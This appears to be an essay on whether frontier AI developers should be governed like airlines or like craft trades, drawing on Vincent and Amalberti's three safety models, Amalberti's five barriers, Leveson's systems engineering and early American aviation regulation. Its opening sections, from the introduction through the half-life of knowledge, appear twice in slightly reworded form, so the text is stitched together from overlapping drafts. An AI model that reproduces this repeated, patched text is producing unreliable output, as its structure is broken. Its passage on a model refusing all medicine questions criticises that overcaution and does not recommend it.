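# Should AI governance follow aviation's strict safety model or an adaptive, craft-like one?

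## The aviation model, the craft model and the one between them

Governments are still deciding how to regulate the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The field is young, but older dangerous trades offer two precedents. An airline follows standard procedures, can replace one qualified pilot with another without affecting safety, answers to outside inspectors and cancels flights when conditions are bad. A surgical team attempting a new operation has few procedures to follow, because nobody has done the operation often enough to write them, and the patient depends on the judgement of the particular people in the room. Should governments treat a frontier AI developer more like the airline or the surgical team?

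Patient safety researchers have studied a version of this question for two decades, because hospitals have tried hard to copy airlines and have not become as safe. In *Safer Healthcare*, Vincent and Amalberti (2016) argue that different kinds of work need different kinds of safety, and they describe three models: ultra-adaptive, high-reliability and ultra-safe. They illustrate these with rock climbing. In the ultra-adaptive model, a climber goes up alone on skill and nerve. In the high-reliability model, a well-drilled team climbs with a plan for emergencies. In the ultra-safe model, a climber refuses to climb unless conditions are perfect.

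### Fishing, firefighting and flying

Deep-sea fishing is their main case of the ultra-adaptive model, in which safety comes from the skill and judgement of individual experts who accept risk as part of the work. Skippers go out in the riskiest conditions because they can catch the most profitable fish then. Experts hold the power in these small crews, and a leader's standing comes more from ability and past catches than from official rank. Newcomers learn by working beside experienced people and by finding out their own limits. Fishermen have few procedures but take them seriously. They also care about reducing danger. Skippers told researchers that they would like an intelligent anti-collision system, which would protect them in poor visibility and let them trawl more freely.

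Firefighters work under the high-reliability model. They don't seek out risk, but it comes with the job, and they broadly understand it even when they can't predict it. The team holds the power, and solo heroics are unwelcome. Members watch for hazards, tell one another what they see, and depart from a procedure only when doing so makes sense to the group and everyone knows about it. They train together by rehearsing flexible routines. After an accident, they first ask how they could have handled the situation better, and then how they could have avoided it.

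Airlines are the standard example of the ultra-safe model. Regulators and supervisors hold the power, and they use it largely to keep front-line staff out of dangerous situations. When the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull erupted in 2010, European aircraft stayed on the ground. Pilots still need a great deal of skill, which lies in carrying out practised routines, including those for emergencies such as an engine fire. In *Approaches to Safety*, a later set of slides, Amalberti puts the point more harshly than the book does, saying that the model permits no improvisation and that training covers only what the organisation expects to happen.

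Under the ultra-safe model, some work doesn't get done. Amalberti (2016), in *Patient Safety, Present and Future*, guessed at the share of working situations that each model rules out: about 1% for the ultra-adaptive model, 5% for the high-reliability model and 15% for the ultra-safe one. He put a question mark after every figure, so these are rough impressions, but the direction seems right. Lintern (2017), in his *Book Review* of the volume, concluded that there would be no deep-sea fishing industry if fishing captains had to work under airline procedures.

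It would be a mistake to read the three models as "no rules", "some rules" and "all rules". Vincent and Amalberti insist that even the most adaptive hospital team relies on a core of procedures that it follows closely. What changes is how much of the safety comes from the rules. Amalberti's slides express this as a sum:

total safety = imposed safety + managed safety

Imposed safety comes from regulations, norms and physical constraints. Managed safety comes from people who recognise a surprise and deal with it. Craft trades rely mostly on managed safety, and ultra-safe industries rely mostly on imposed safety. Amalberti also claims that large safety improvements always reduce managed safety, because people who never have to improvise lose the ability. Nobody can measure either kind in practice, so treating total safety as their sum is shorthand for a trade-off. If Amalberti is right, a regulator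 who applies airline rules to a field full of surprises reduces its ability to cope with them.

Which model a trade can use depends on how stable its conditions are. Vincent and Amalberti think that very high levels of safety are possible only in very controlled environments, and they show the same people changing models as conditions change. An emergency surgery team may work as a high-reliability team on a Tuesday morning, with full staff and laboratories open, and fall back on individual improvisation on a Sunday night. Fighter pilots fly under something close to airline discipline in peacetime and under the ultra-adaptive model in war, and they have trouble switching in either direction. Pilots returning from war keep bending rules, while newly deployed ones miss opportunities in the first days because they are out of practice.

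Operations also move between models over the years. Early transplant surgery was ultra-adaptive and depended on the daring of both surgeon and patient. Much surgery now follows the high-reliability model, and units that only treat cataracts or hernias come close to ultra-safe, partly because they choose their patients carefully. The surgical team attempting a new procedure may therefore be at an early stage of a shift that others have already made.

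The speed of change also matters. Amalberti puts the half-life of knowledge, the time it takes for half of what practitioners know to go out of date, at 13 years in civil aviation, about 5.5 in healthcare and 2.9 in the software industry. He doesn't explain how he got the aviation and software figures, and I wouldn't rely on the decimals, but there is clearly less time to test a procedure in software than in aviation before it goes out of date.

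## The aviation model, the craft model and the one between them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The field is young, and governments are still deciding what rules its developers should follow. Two older dangerous trades, aviation and surgery, offer very different precedents. An airline flies by standard procedures, can replace one qualified pilot with another without any change in safety, answers to outside inspectors and cancels flights when conditions are bad. A surgical team attempting a new operation has few procedures to follow, because nobody has done the operation often enough to write them, so the patient depends on the judgement of that particular team. Should governments treat a frontier AI developer more like the airline or more like the surgical team?

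Patient safety researchers have worked on a version of this question for two decades, because hospitals have tried hard to copy airlines but have not become as safe. In *Safer Healthcare*, Vincent and Amalberti (2016) argue that different kinds of work need different kinds of safety, and they describe three models: ultra-adaptive, high-reliability and ultra-safe. They illustrate these with rock climbing. The ultra-adaptive climber goes up alone on skill and nerve, the high-reliability team is well drilled and has a plan for emergencies, and the ultra-safe climber refuses to climb unless conditions are perfect.

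### Fishing, firefighting and flying

The main example of the ultra-adaptive model, in which safety comes from the skill and judgement of individual experts who accept risk as part of the work, is deep-sea fishing. Skippers seek out the riskiest conditions to catch the most profitable fish at the best times. Experts hold the power, crews are small, and a leader's standing comes more from ability and past performance than from official rank. Newcomers learn by working beside experienced people and finding out their own limits. There are few procedures, but fishermen take them seriously. Skippers still care about safety and want an intelligent anti-collision system, which would protect them in poor visibility and also let them trawl more freely.

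Firefighters work under the high-reliability model. They don't seek out risk, but it comes with the job, and they broadly understand it even when they can't fully predict it. The team holds the power, and solo heroics are unwelcome. Members watch for hazards, tell one another what they see, and depart from a procedure only when doing so makes sense to the group and everyone knows about it. They train together by rehearsing flexible routines. After an accident, they ask first how they could have handled the situation better, and only then how they could have avoided it.

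Airlines are the standard example of the ultra-safe model. Regulators and supervisors hold the power and use it largely to keep front-line staff out of dangerous situations. For example, when the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull erupted in 2010, European aircraft stayed on the ground. Pilots still need great skill, but they use it to carry out practised routines, including those for emergencies such as an engine fire. In *Approaches to Safety*, a later set of slides, Amalberti puts this more harshly than the book does. He says the model permits no improvisation and training covers only what the organisation expects to happen.

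The ultra-safe model prevents some work from being done. In *Patient Safety, Present and Future*, Amalberti (2016) guessed that the ultra-adaptive model rules out about 1% of working situations, the high-reliability model 5% and the ultra-safe model 15%. He put a question mark after every figure, so these are rough impressions, but the order seems right. Lintern (2017), in his *Book Review* of the volume, concluded that there would be no deep-sea fishing industry if fishing captains had to work under airline procedures.

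It would be a mistake to read the three models as a choice about whether to have rules. Vincent and Amalberti insist that even the most adaptive hospital team relies on a core of procedures that it follows closely. What changes is how much of the safety comes from the rules. Amalberti's slides express this as a sum:

total safety = imposed safety + managed safety

Imposed safety comes from regulations, norms and other constraints, while managed safety comes from people who recognise a surprise and deal with it. Most safety is managed in a craft trade and imposed in an ultra-safe industry. Amalberti makes the stronger claim that significant safety improvements always come at the expense of managed safety. Adding the two kinds together is shorthand for a trade-off, since the slides don't show how to measure either. If this claim is right, a regulator who applies airline rules to a field full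 of surprises reduces the field's ability to handle them.

Which model a trade can use depends on how stable its conditions are. Vincent and Amalberti think very high safety is possible only in very controlled environments, and they describe the same people shifting between models as conditions change. An emergency surgery team may work as a high-reliability team on a Tuesday morning and fall back on a more adaptive approach on a Sunday night, when it is short of staff and has no laboratory. Fighter pilots fly under something close to airline discipline in peacetime and under the ultra-adaptive model in war. Pilots returning from war keep bending rules, and newly deployed ones miss opportunities in the first days because they are out of practice.

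Operations also move from one model to another over the years. Early transplant surgery was ultra-adaptive and depended on the surgeon's willingness to take risks, and even more on the patient's. Much surgery now follows the high-reliability model, and units that do only cataracts or hernias come close to ultra-safe, partly because they select their patients carefully. So the surgical team attempting a new operation may be at an early stage of the same shift.

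The speed of change also matters. Amalberti gives the half-life of knowledge, roughly the time for half of what practitioners know to go out of date, as 13 years in civil aviation, 5.5 in healthcare and 2.9 in the software industry. He doesn't explain the aviation and software figures in his slides, and the decimals deserve little weight. Still, there is clearly less time to test a procedure for software before it goes out of date than there is for aircraft.

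### The scale of fatal risk

Vincent and Amalberti place all these trades on one scale by the risk of death per exposure, such as a flight or an operation. The scale runs from about 1 in 100 to less than 1 in a million. Most of the numbers come from an earlier article, *Five System Barriers to Achieving Ultrasafe Health Care* (Amalberti, Auroy and colleagues, 2005).

| Fatal or catastrophic events per exposure | Examples in Amalberti and colleagues |
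|---|---|
| About 1 in 100, or worse | Climbers who have reached more than three Himalayan peaks of 8,000 metres (worse than 1 in 30); repair of complex heart defects in children |
| About 1 in 10,000 | Surgery overall; charter airlines; small chemical companies |
| About 1 in 100,000 | Larger French chemical companies |
| About 1 in a million, or better | Large airlines; nuclear power; European railways |

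These figures are less exact than they look. Civil aviation counts accidents per million departures and military aviation counts them per flight hour, while road safety often uses distance travelled, which makes driving look safer relative to flying than it is. Some of the medical rates come from large databases and others from local estimates. Amalberti and colleagues wrote that they meant to reason about "relative ranking rather than precise safety values", and the same caution applies to the 2016 version. The ranking is probably still right, because the industries are so far apart that a tenfold error would not put Himalayan climbing anywhere near commercial flying.

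Vincent and Amalberti estimate that the best and worst operators within any one model differ in safety by about a factor of ten. For fishing, they cite fatal accident rates that vary by a factor of 4 between French ship owners and by a factor of 9 worldwide. For airlines, they cite industry statistics published in 2011 that show 0.63 accidents per million departures in Western countries and 7.41 in African countries, a factor of 12. They say the same factor applies to the high-reliability model but give no figures for it.

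They infer that a trade can hope to become about ten times safer without changing its model, and that any larger gain requires changing it. A factor of ten is one step out of four on a scale that covers a ten-thousandfold range. The inference is loose, because a gap between operators today isn't the same as the gain open to any one of them, and airlines on different continents also work with different airports and supervision. The 2005 article provides better support. It reports that the chemical industry and road safety borrowed the tools of the safest industries, made important gains, and then levelled off well short of aviation and nuclear power. Amalberti and colleagues blame the trade-offs those industries had accepted between safety and performance, since neither tools nor competence seemed to be lacking.

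It is hard for an industry to change its safety model from within. According to Vincent and Amalberti, the change requires new working conditions, so regulators usually force it after a disaster, and the industry gives up some flexibility in making the switch.

The safest industries also have two problems. One is diminishing returns to rules: each new rule adds less safety than the last, and together the rules can end up doing harm. The other is one-off accidents, whose combination of causes has not occurred before and is unlikely to recur, so investigating them may do little to prevent the next accident. Elvik, writing about Norway's railways, asks the related question of whether a very safe system runs out of the information it needs to improve.

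### Surgeons, anaesthetists and what "craft" means

Most patients ask for their surgeon by name and remember the name afterwards, because they believe the result could depend on who operates. Few think this about the anaesthetist, just as few airline passengers care who is flying the plane. Amalberti and colleagues call the surgeon a craftsman and the anaesthetist an "equivalent actor", meaning a professional whom any qualified colleague can replace without changing safety. Anaesthetists and airline pilots have in effect given up their individuality for a reliable standard.

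The article puts the risk of catastrophe at close to 1 in a million per anaesthetic and nearer to 1 in 10,000 for surgery. Some of that hundredfold gap must come from the patients, because the anaesthetic figure covers only healthy patients, while the surgical figure covers surgery in general, including operations on people who are ill. The article also warns that practitioners can be interchangeable only in stable conditions, which pharmacy and planned anaesthesia have and emergency surgery mostly lacks.

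In a craft-like field, results depend on who does the work, because methods are not yet standard. A field can be craft-like without being ultra-adaptive. Fishing skippers' work is both, but surgeons' work is often only craft-like. Amalberti and colleagues say that by the time the move from craftsman to equivalent actor becomes the obstacle, a profession has already accepted limits on individual discretion and learned to work in teams. They list the surgical ward under the high-reliability model, and the 2016 book does the same with elective surgery. The article's other craftsmen include small producers of cheese and fireworks, whose distinctive products vary widely in quality and who do not seek out danger.

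This matters for AI policy because it means the airline and the surgeon are not the only models to choose from. A developer could depend heavily on the judgement of a few researchers and still work in disciplined teams, accept an outside veto and refuse to proceed under certain conditions. If AI development is a craft, that is a reason not to treat its staff as equivalent actors, but it doesn't follow that society should accept the risks of deep-sea fishing.

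Vincent and Amalberti acknowledge that the boundaries between the three models are blurred. Their book presents nuclear power both as one of the industries that gave rise to research on high reliability and as an example of the ultra-safe model. They also say that their ideas still need testing in practice. Other researchers have found the scheme usable. *Electronic ordering and the management of treatment interdependencies*, a study of chemotherapy for children, treats the models as points on a continuum, with each clinic expected to show its own mixture.

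### Where frontier AI comes in

Developers of frontier AI rely heavily on evaluations, which test what a model can do, tends to do, or can be stopped from doing. Many also publish a frontier safety framework, a policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the frameworks of a dozen companies, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. The frameworks all include thresholds at which a capability would pose severe risk, protection against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), measures against misuse after release, and conditions for halting deployment plans.

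A halting condition resembles the rule that keeps an aircraft on the ground in volcanic ash, but the two differ in who sets and enforces them. *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, a study by the European think tank CFG, reports that in other safety-critical industries, government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk and outside inspectors check that companies keep to it. It found that, as of early 2025, AI companies mostly governed themselves under voluntary commitments. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes corporate practice as moving from principles towards specific requirements in research, evaluation and deployment. Airlines also follow specific requirements, but such requirements don't by themselves move power from the company to a regulator.

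No published work appears to apply the three-model scheme to AI developers, so the comparison combines two literatures that have developed separately. Existing work on AI within industrial safety, such as Marsden and Steyer (2025), in *AI and safety management*, concerns factories and regulators that use AI rather than AI developers.

Writers on AI have nonetheless taken up parts of the scheme, especially the high-reliability model. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, argued that in high-risk uses the people and the AI system must together work as a high-reliability organisation. Hendrycks and colleagues (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, recommend the same practices to AI developers but say that developers must go beyond them because the risks are new. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for auditors to look beyond written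 policies and ask whether a company's staff actively search for hidden weaknesses before these cause an incident. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws on the same research, warns that a safety culture is not a component that a company can install. A regulator can require a checklist much more easily than it can require a team to speak up about hazards.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews research that draws lessons for AI from nuclear power, civil aviation, medicines and finance, and finds it generally optimistic that proven frameworks can be adapted. Writers who look closely at how well aviation's model fits AI tend to be more cautious. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that aviation's certification requirements can apply to the documents that specify how an AI system should behave, but not to the system itself. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*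 (2026) calls the analogy imperfect because AI capabilities change quickly and because people disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about what makes an aircraft airworthy.

*Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, an essay by an AI safety researcher, addresses the source of that disagreement. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a hypothetical system with broadly human-level abilities.) Engineers who build very reliable products know exactly what the product should do in every situation that matters, know the conditions it will meet, and understand it well enough to predict its performance from its parts. Airline procedures depend on aircraft that engineers understand this well. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2023 that most AI researchers did not understand how to reduce the overall risk from AI, and that improving one measure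 of a model's safety often did not lower that risk.

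## What safety theory says about rules in young industries

*Navigating Safety* (Amalberti, 2013) argues that industries age, and that safety measures that suit an industry at one age can harm it at another. Amalberti was head of safety and human factors at Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities until 1999 and later advised on safety in health care. He doesn't discuss AI, but his account provides most of the case for thinking AI is too young for airline rules, as well as several points against that view.

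### How an industry ages

Amalberti adapts his model of a technology's life cycle from Thomas Hughes's work on the growth of electric power. In it, a technology appears, spreads, becomes very safe and dies, and then a different technology meets the same need. He thinks a full cycle now takes between 30 and a little over 100 years.

At the start of an industry, a few inventors work on a small number of prototypes, sometimes in secret. Safety isn't a priority, and accidents are likely. Amalberti says these accidents generally kill the inventors and do little harm to anyone else.

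The "quality period" comes next and lasts for decades. Engineers and sales staff take over the product and keep the inventors at a distance, so that they don't hold it back or confuse customers with rival versions. Safety improves quickly as a by-product of technical progress, without a safety department to direct it. Regulation also grows. Some rules limit the product itself, for example by setting a maximum toxic concentration, while others require independent checks or medical examinations for staff. The public tolerates accidents because the technology is promising. Courts are lenient too, since a company can plead that nobody knew enough at the time, and it has often fixed the fault before the trial. In Amalberti's example, scheduled aeroplane flights from 1935 to 1955 were more dangerous than the last Zeppelins had been, but air travel grew rapidly.

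In the late "safety period", progress slows and accidents become rare, but people stop accepting them. Safety departments appear, and governments write rules in response to particular accidents. After a fire in the Mont Blanc tunnel killed 39 people in 1999, France spent about €50 million on a few major Alpine tunnels where hardly anyone had died in 20 years. According to Amalberti, the state spent significantly less on all road safety over the same period, when more than 8,000 people died on French roads each year.

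Finally, the cost of safety reduces profits, companies return to basic research, and one heavily publicised accident ends the old technology, as the Hindenburg disaster did with the airship. Amalberti expected satellite-guided flight to replace aviation with pilots in the cockpit around 2030 to 2040. That now looks optimistic, because the MIT safety engineer Nancy Leveson reports in *Safety-III* that the American aviation regulator is resisting airlines that want even one pilot fewer. The life cycle seems more useful for describing past changes than for predicting when the next ones will happen.

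### Can too much ambition cause accidents?

Two of Amalberti's claims matter most for AI policy. He calls safety institutions "an emergent property of systems that are already safe", meaning societies build them once a technology works well and people have something to lose. He also claims that a badly chosen safety strategy, especially an over-ambitious one, eventually causes safety failures.

He explains the second claim by saying that stricter rules reduce managed safety. Vincent and Amalberti add that a new standard can destabilise weaker organisations, because demands rise faster than their ability to meet them. They say health care has very few strategies for managing the period between announcing a standard and reaching it.

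The best evidence in Amalberti's book concerns crew resource management, which trains pilots in teamwork and other non-technical skills. The American regulator recommended this training in 1988 without requiring it, and by 1993 more than 70% of American airlines had a programme. Formal regulations followed only in 2001. France issued a detailed and ambitious decree in 1993 with a short deadline. By Amalberti's account, Air France was the only airline with a compliant training tool, and a 2006 study found that officials certified compliance erratically and were lenient in following up.

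The French rule required more than the industry could deliver, and officials came to tolerate the shortfall. But American airlines had a head start, since United had introduced its programme in 1982, and Amalberti doesn't compare the two countries' accident rates. So the case shows that an over-ambitious rule can become a formality, but not that it causes accidents. That stronger claim is also hard to test, because unless someone can say beforehand how much ambition is too much, they can call any failed strategy too ambitious.

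### The argument that AI is too young

Applied to AI, Amalberti's ideas suggest the following argument:

1. Frontier AI is in an early phase of its industrial life cycle.
2. Industries in an early phase need freedom to adapt.
3. Therefore, aviation-style rules for frontier AI are premature.

The first premise is only partly true. Frontier AI looks young because its methods are unsettled and quickly go out of date. But developers already sell it to the general public, as companies do in the quality period, and they publish safety policies amid public alarm, which Amalberti associates with the end of the cycle. AI may be ageing unusually fast, but it is more likely that people used to safe aircraft and medicines expect the same of a new technology from the start. If so, AI is an exception to the claim that safety institutions emerge in systems that are already safe, because its institutions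 are arriving before anyone has shown that the systems are safe.

The second premise is plausible for detailed working procedures, since a rule that fixes a method can outlast its usefulness. But in Amalberti's account, limits on the product, independent checks and licences all arrive during the quality period, when the industry is improving rapidly and engineers are still changing the design. He places the specialised safety bureaucracy and the many rules written in reaction to accidents late in the cycle. A young industry may therefore need freedom in how it works without needing unlimited freedom to take risks.

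The weakest part of the case is the claim that leaving safety until later is tolerable because early accidents mostly kill inventors. That depends on there being few prototypes and few people near them, and neither condition holds for an AI product with a billion users. If each person used it once a day and one use in a million went seriously wrong, which is roughly the rate of catastrophe per exposure in the safest industries, there would be 1,000 serious failures every day. Unlike most surgeons' mistakes, these failures may also be connected, because every copy of a model has the same weaknesses. Someone who discovers one can exploit it everywhere at once.

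A defender of the argument could fairly answer that most AI errors are trivial, and that a product with a billion users is no longer a prototype. Even a billion users may face only minor harm, so the case for early rules has to rest on the possibility of severe harm. If the real prototypes are the unreleased models, a regulator could be strict about release and more relaxed about research. But a laboratory contains a model less securely than a hangar contains an aircraft, because a thief can copy the weights, and a model with internet access can affect outsiders before anyone has decided to release it.

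Early aviation doesn't fit the observation very well either. By the mid-1930s, passengers were dying along with crews, and the public tolerated the deaths because it wanted what aircraft offered. Those passengers had at least chosen to fly, while victims of AI-assisted fraud never chose to be exposed to the risk.

The conclusion would be too broad even if both premises were true, because "aviation-style rules" covers several different things. Standard procedures for researchers may well be premature, but that doesn't mean an outside veto on dangerous releases is too, since a regulator can forbid an outcome without knowing the best way to avoid it.

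### Five barriers to becoming very safe

Amalberti and colleagues offer a more detailed guide to the rules an industry needs at each stage. They compared industries including aviation, nuclear power, chemicals, food, road transport and health care. They called a trait a barrier if all work at or below a certain level of safety had it and no safer work did. They found five barriers, and an industry has to deal with each in turn to keep getting safer, although they can overlap.

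The first barrier is refusing to accept limits on maximum performance. Where the prevailing attitude is to do whatever it takes to reach the target, the risk of catastrophe approaches 1 in 100 per exposure. The people who take these risks are often the best in their field, and the boldest experts have the most accidents, so Amalberti and colleagues stress that incompetence isn't the cause. Airlines crossed this barrier by accepting limits that bind even capable crews. For example, no pilot may take off without the minimum equipment.

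Frontier AI developers have begun to accept, in principle, that some models should not be released. The safety frameworks that METR compared all contain conditions for halting deployment plans. But a company that writes its own limit can also rewrite it when a competitor gets ahead. Such a limit has been properly tested only when the company has kept to it even though doing so put it at a disadvantage.

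To cross the next barrier, professionals have to give up some of their autonomy. Amalberti and colleagues compare this to traffic, in which each driver has a destination but can't behave as if the road were empty. In nuclear power, the accident at Three Mile Island led to industry-wide norms. Operators accepted less independence and more reporting of near misses because a disaster at any one plant threatened them all. They also made money from the change because they had fewer shutdowns. Hospitals have found it harder to make this change. When surgery overruns, the operating team may handle it well, but the ward waiting for the patient has not been part of the team and isn't prepared.

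AI developers have the same motive as the nuclear operators, since a catastrophe at one company would probably bring restrictions on all of them. But they have not yet given up as much independence as the operators did. CFG found that they mostly governed themselves in early 2025, and *Frontier AI Auditing* was still arguing for outside auditors in 2026.

The move from craftsman to equivalent actor comes third, and AI developers are further from it. It requires a common standard, but *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) reports disagreement over what an evaluation should measure, so two competent evaluators could examine the same model and reach different verdicts. Requiring one method would make their verdicts agree without making them correct. Since this step also depends on stable conditions, the theory does support the view that airline rules would be premature here.

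The fourth, subtler barrier appears in systems that are already fairly safe. As accidents become rarer, the public and the courts punish them more heavily, and professionals begin to protect themselves by imposing restrictions on everyone else. Senior leaders then have to judge whether each restriction makes the whole system safer or only moves the risk elsewhere. For example, after a scandal over HIV-infected transfusions in the 1980s, the French authorities added dozens of controls to the blood supply. The risk of infection fell sharply, but donors lost confidence, paperwork grew and many doctors chose to use less blood. Severe anaemia, which had almost disappeared, came back.

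An AI company could make the same mistake by training its model to refuse any question about medicines. The company would be safer from lawsuits, but some of its users would turn to a worse source. Because AI attracted public attention so early, its developers may face this problem before they have dealt with the earlier barriers. Somebody with authority over both the product and its safeguards has to weigh one against the other, so adding a safety department won't solve the problem. Since each company can see only its own part of the risk, some of these decisions probably have to be made outside the companies.

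The last barrier is complexity, which builds up as an industry adds rules without removing any. France revised its fire regulations for hospitals five times in eight years with little data on whether they prevented fires, and aviation regulators kept adding rules long after accident rates had levelled off. Amalberti and colleagues recommend that industries at this stage simplify, drop unproductive rules and give professionals more freedom. AI developers as a group have not reached this stage. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* describes them as still moving from broad principles to specific requirements, so most of their rules are too new for anyone to know which are useless.

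The order in which an industry tackles the barriers matters as much as what the barriers are. Amalberti and colleagues wrote in 2005 that aviation had worked on the first three during the 1980s and 1990s and had then turned to the last two, while health care had yet to master even the first. They concluded that hospitals would misdirect their efforts if they worked on the same problems as airlines. A government that copied today's aviation rulebook for AI would make the same mistake. But the same reasoning implies that AI developers should start with firm limits on what they will do and less freedom to decide alone, both of which are part of the aviation model. The theory therefore supports adopting some of aviation's rules early and delaying others.

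### Different rules for different AI work

AI development is many activities, though the discussion so far has treated it as one. Vincent and Amalberti say of health care that it "is 20 different industries under one banner". Hospital pharmacies and radiotherapy units, which they call islands of reliability, do highly standardised work. An emergency department has to adapt by the hour because nobody controls who arrives. The comparison with aviation therefore works only for some tasks. The checks before an operation resemble those before take-off, but the operation itself has little in common with a flight.

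Amalberti and colleagues had already proposed dividing medicine into two tiers, ultra-safe and high-reliability. The ultra-safe tier would cover work with well-codified expertise, staff who can mostly follow rules and a predictable intake of patients. The high-reliability tier would cover work in which staff often have to reason from their own knowledge about unusual cases. The same criteria roughly divide AI work.

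| Activity | What is stable | What keeps changing | Closest safety model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securing model weights | The aim, and most access controls | The attackers' methods | Ultra-safe, with regular testing by experts |
| Training runs | Approvals, logging, conditions for stopping | What the finished model can do | High-reliability, with some fixed rules |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | The duty to test before release | The tests and what they mean | High-reliability, and still craft-like |
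| Monitoring after release | Record-keeping and reporting | Users, misuse and the model's surroundings | High-reliability |

Securing model weights is the best candidate for strict rules like aviation's. The aim is always to stop unauthorised people from copying the files, and a company can specify who may have access, on which machines and with whose approval. Any trained employee should be able to follow these procedures, and an outside inspector can check them. But thieves look for weaknesses in fixed controls, so experts need to keep testing them by trying to break in.

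Strict rules suit only part of a training run. A company can standardise how staff approve, record and stop a run, but nobody can fully specify in advance what the resulting model will be able to do. Surgery is similar, because the team follows a strict checklist beforehand but must then respond to what it finds.

Evaluations of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone build a weapon, are the least settled of the four. A new model may need new tests, and a model may score poorly because the test is weak rather than because the model is harmless. A regulator can still require a developer to test before release, keep the results and let outsiders examine them. Prescribing one test and treating a pass as proof of safety would be much riskier.

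Monitoring a model after release resembles work in an emergency department, since users bring problems that nobody planned for. But public demand prevents hospitals from limiting the flow of patients, which Amalberti and colleagues see as a direct threat to crossing the first barrier. An AI developer can restrict access, release a model gradually or withdraw it. Surgeons may also have to attempt a dangerous operation because the patient will die without it, while companies rarely have such a strong reason to release a model before they understand it. AI developers could therefore refuse risky conditions more easily than most hospitals can, even where their work is just as unpredictable.

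### How far to trust the theory

The five barriers come from comparing industries, and nobody has tested them by experiment. Aviation differs from surgery in many ways besides how interchangeable its staff are. For example, surgical patients are usually ill, while most airline passengers are healthy. With so few industries and so many differences, a researcher could probably find other traits that separate the safe industries from the unsafe ones equally well. Defenders can reply that nobody will ever assign industries to safety regimes at random, and that the history of single industries also supports the barriers. Nuclear operators, for instance, became safer as they gave up autonomy. But technology and training improved over the same years, so such histories offer only modest support. The barriers are more useful as a list of things to check than as a law of how industries develop.

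How industries have developed also doesn't settle how they should develop. Early aviators accepted appalling risks, but that is no reason for every new industry to do so. Amalberti's best reply is his argument, separate from the history, that rules that go beyond what people know make them less able to handle surprises. This is a good argument against prescribing methods too soon, but a much weaker one for leaving the public exposed to risk, especially when regulators can now learn from a century of other industries' accidents.

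Leveson offers the most direct challenge to the idea that aviation's approach suits only stable work. She describes air transport as a complex system that depends heavily on people and constantly adapts, much like health care. In her view, it became safe because engineers designed the whole system, including its management, training and regulation, to control hazards. They started with the losses they wanted to prevent, worked back to the conditions that could cause them, and tried to design those conditions out. If hospital staff might connect a feeding tube to the wrong line, for example, the best solution is to make connectors that don't fit together, and a policy telling nurses to be careful is a poor substitute.

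Leveson says that designing safety into a system from the first concept is easier, and usually more effective, than adding it later. If she is right, a young industry is the best place for safety engineering, and Amalberti's late safety period is what happens when companies put it off. She also sharply criticises the high-reliability model, saying that organisations that followed its principles religiously had some of the worst accidents of the past 30 years, and citing the Texas City refinery explosion and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Well-trained teams can't make up for bad system design. At Fukushima, skilled operators tried to respond, but the tsunami had flooded the electrical equipment they needed, which was in the basement.

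Leveson is arguing with other safety theorists here, not with Amalberti, and her views differ from his less than it might seem. She rejects the belief that adaptable people can make up for poor design. But she doesn't want staff to follow procedures blindly, and she expects pilots to improvise when procedures fail. A supporter of Amalberti could accept all of this and still object to detailed rules for AI researchers, because systems engineering isn't the same as writing many detailed rules.

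Leveson's case has weaknesses too. Her claim that systems engineering made aviation safe is also a comparison across industries, and several of the health care applications she calls promising are master's theses and workshop talks. A harder problem for AI is that engineers can design out only the hazards they understand, and they often don't know why a model behaves as it does. Her supporters can answer that her method covers the whole system, and that a developer who doesn't fully understand a model can still control who uses it, what it can connect to and who can switch it off.

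That answer is right but incomplete. By her own account, people can recover from a dangerous situation only if they can tell that something is wrong, get accurate information in time and have some means of acting. AI developers can build the means of acting now, through access controls and the ability to shut a model down. Whether they would notice the danger in time depends on how well they can measure what their models do.

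## How aviation and other industries moved from craft to standards

If Amalberti is right that safety institutions emerge only in systems that are already safe, strict rules should arrive late in an industry's history. American aviation, which people want to copy because of its later safety record, fits this theory only in part.

### American aviation after 1926

In the early 1920s, American pilots and aircraft needed no federal licence or certificate. Companies that hoped to make money from air transport expected this to end in disaster and pressed the government to set safety standards, according to *William P. MacCracken, Jr*, a short history by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA writes elsewhere that industry leaders also believed the aeroplane couldn't reach its full commercial potential without federal action. President Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act in May 1926,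 so regulation came early and largely because the industry wanted it.

The first regulations followed in December. Aircraft flying commercially between states or abroad needed a licence and an identification number, and their pilots and mechanics needed licences too. The new Aeronautics Branch chose doctors around the country to examine pilots, and its inspectors tested aircraft. The rules came in gradually. Those who applied by the spring of 1927 could carry on as before until July, and those who didn't apply risked a $500 fine. France's 1993 decree on pilot training, by contrast, set a short deadline that most of the industry couldn't meet.

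The government also gave pilots navigation aids in return. By early 1929, the Branch had finished lighting an airway across the continent, and by that summer its radio beacons marked a continuous course from Omaha to New York.

Parks (2011) notes in *The first regulations* that the 1926 Act gave the government almost the same tasks that the FAA has today. The detailed rules built up over the next 85 years, and by 2011 the federal aviation rules ran to more than 3,600 pages. A government that wanted to copy aviation could therefore adopt the main powers without adopting all the detailed rules.

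The effect of the early rules is hard to measure because no federal agency was responsible for investigating civil crashes before 1926, which left patchy figures for the unregulated years, and because aircraft and navigation improved quickly afterwards. The rules did leave a large gap in air traffic control. Lesley Kennedy, in an article for the History Channel, cites an FAA report on midair collisions that recorded 410 civil accidents between 1938 and 1960. Only 32 involved a passenger plane, but 22 of those were fatal. In 1956, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, where no controller was keeping them apart, and all 128 people aboard died. Congress created the FAA two years later.

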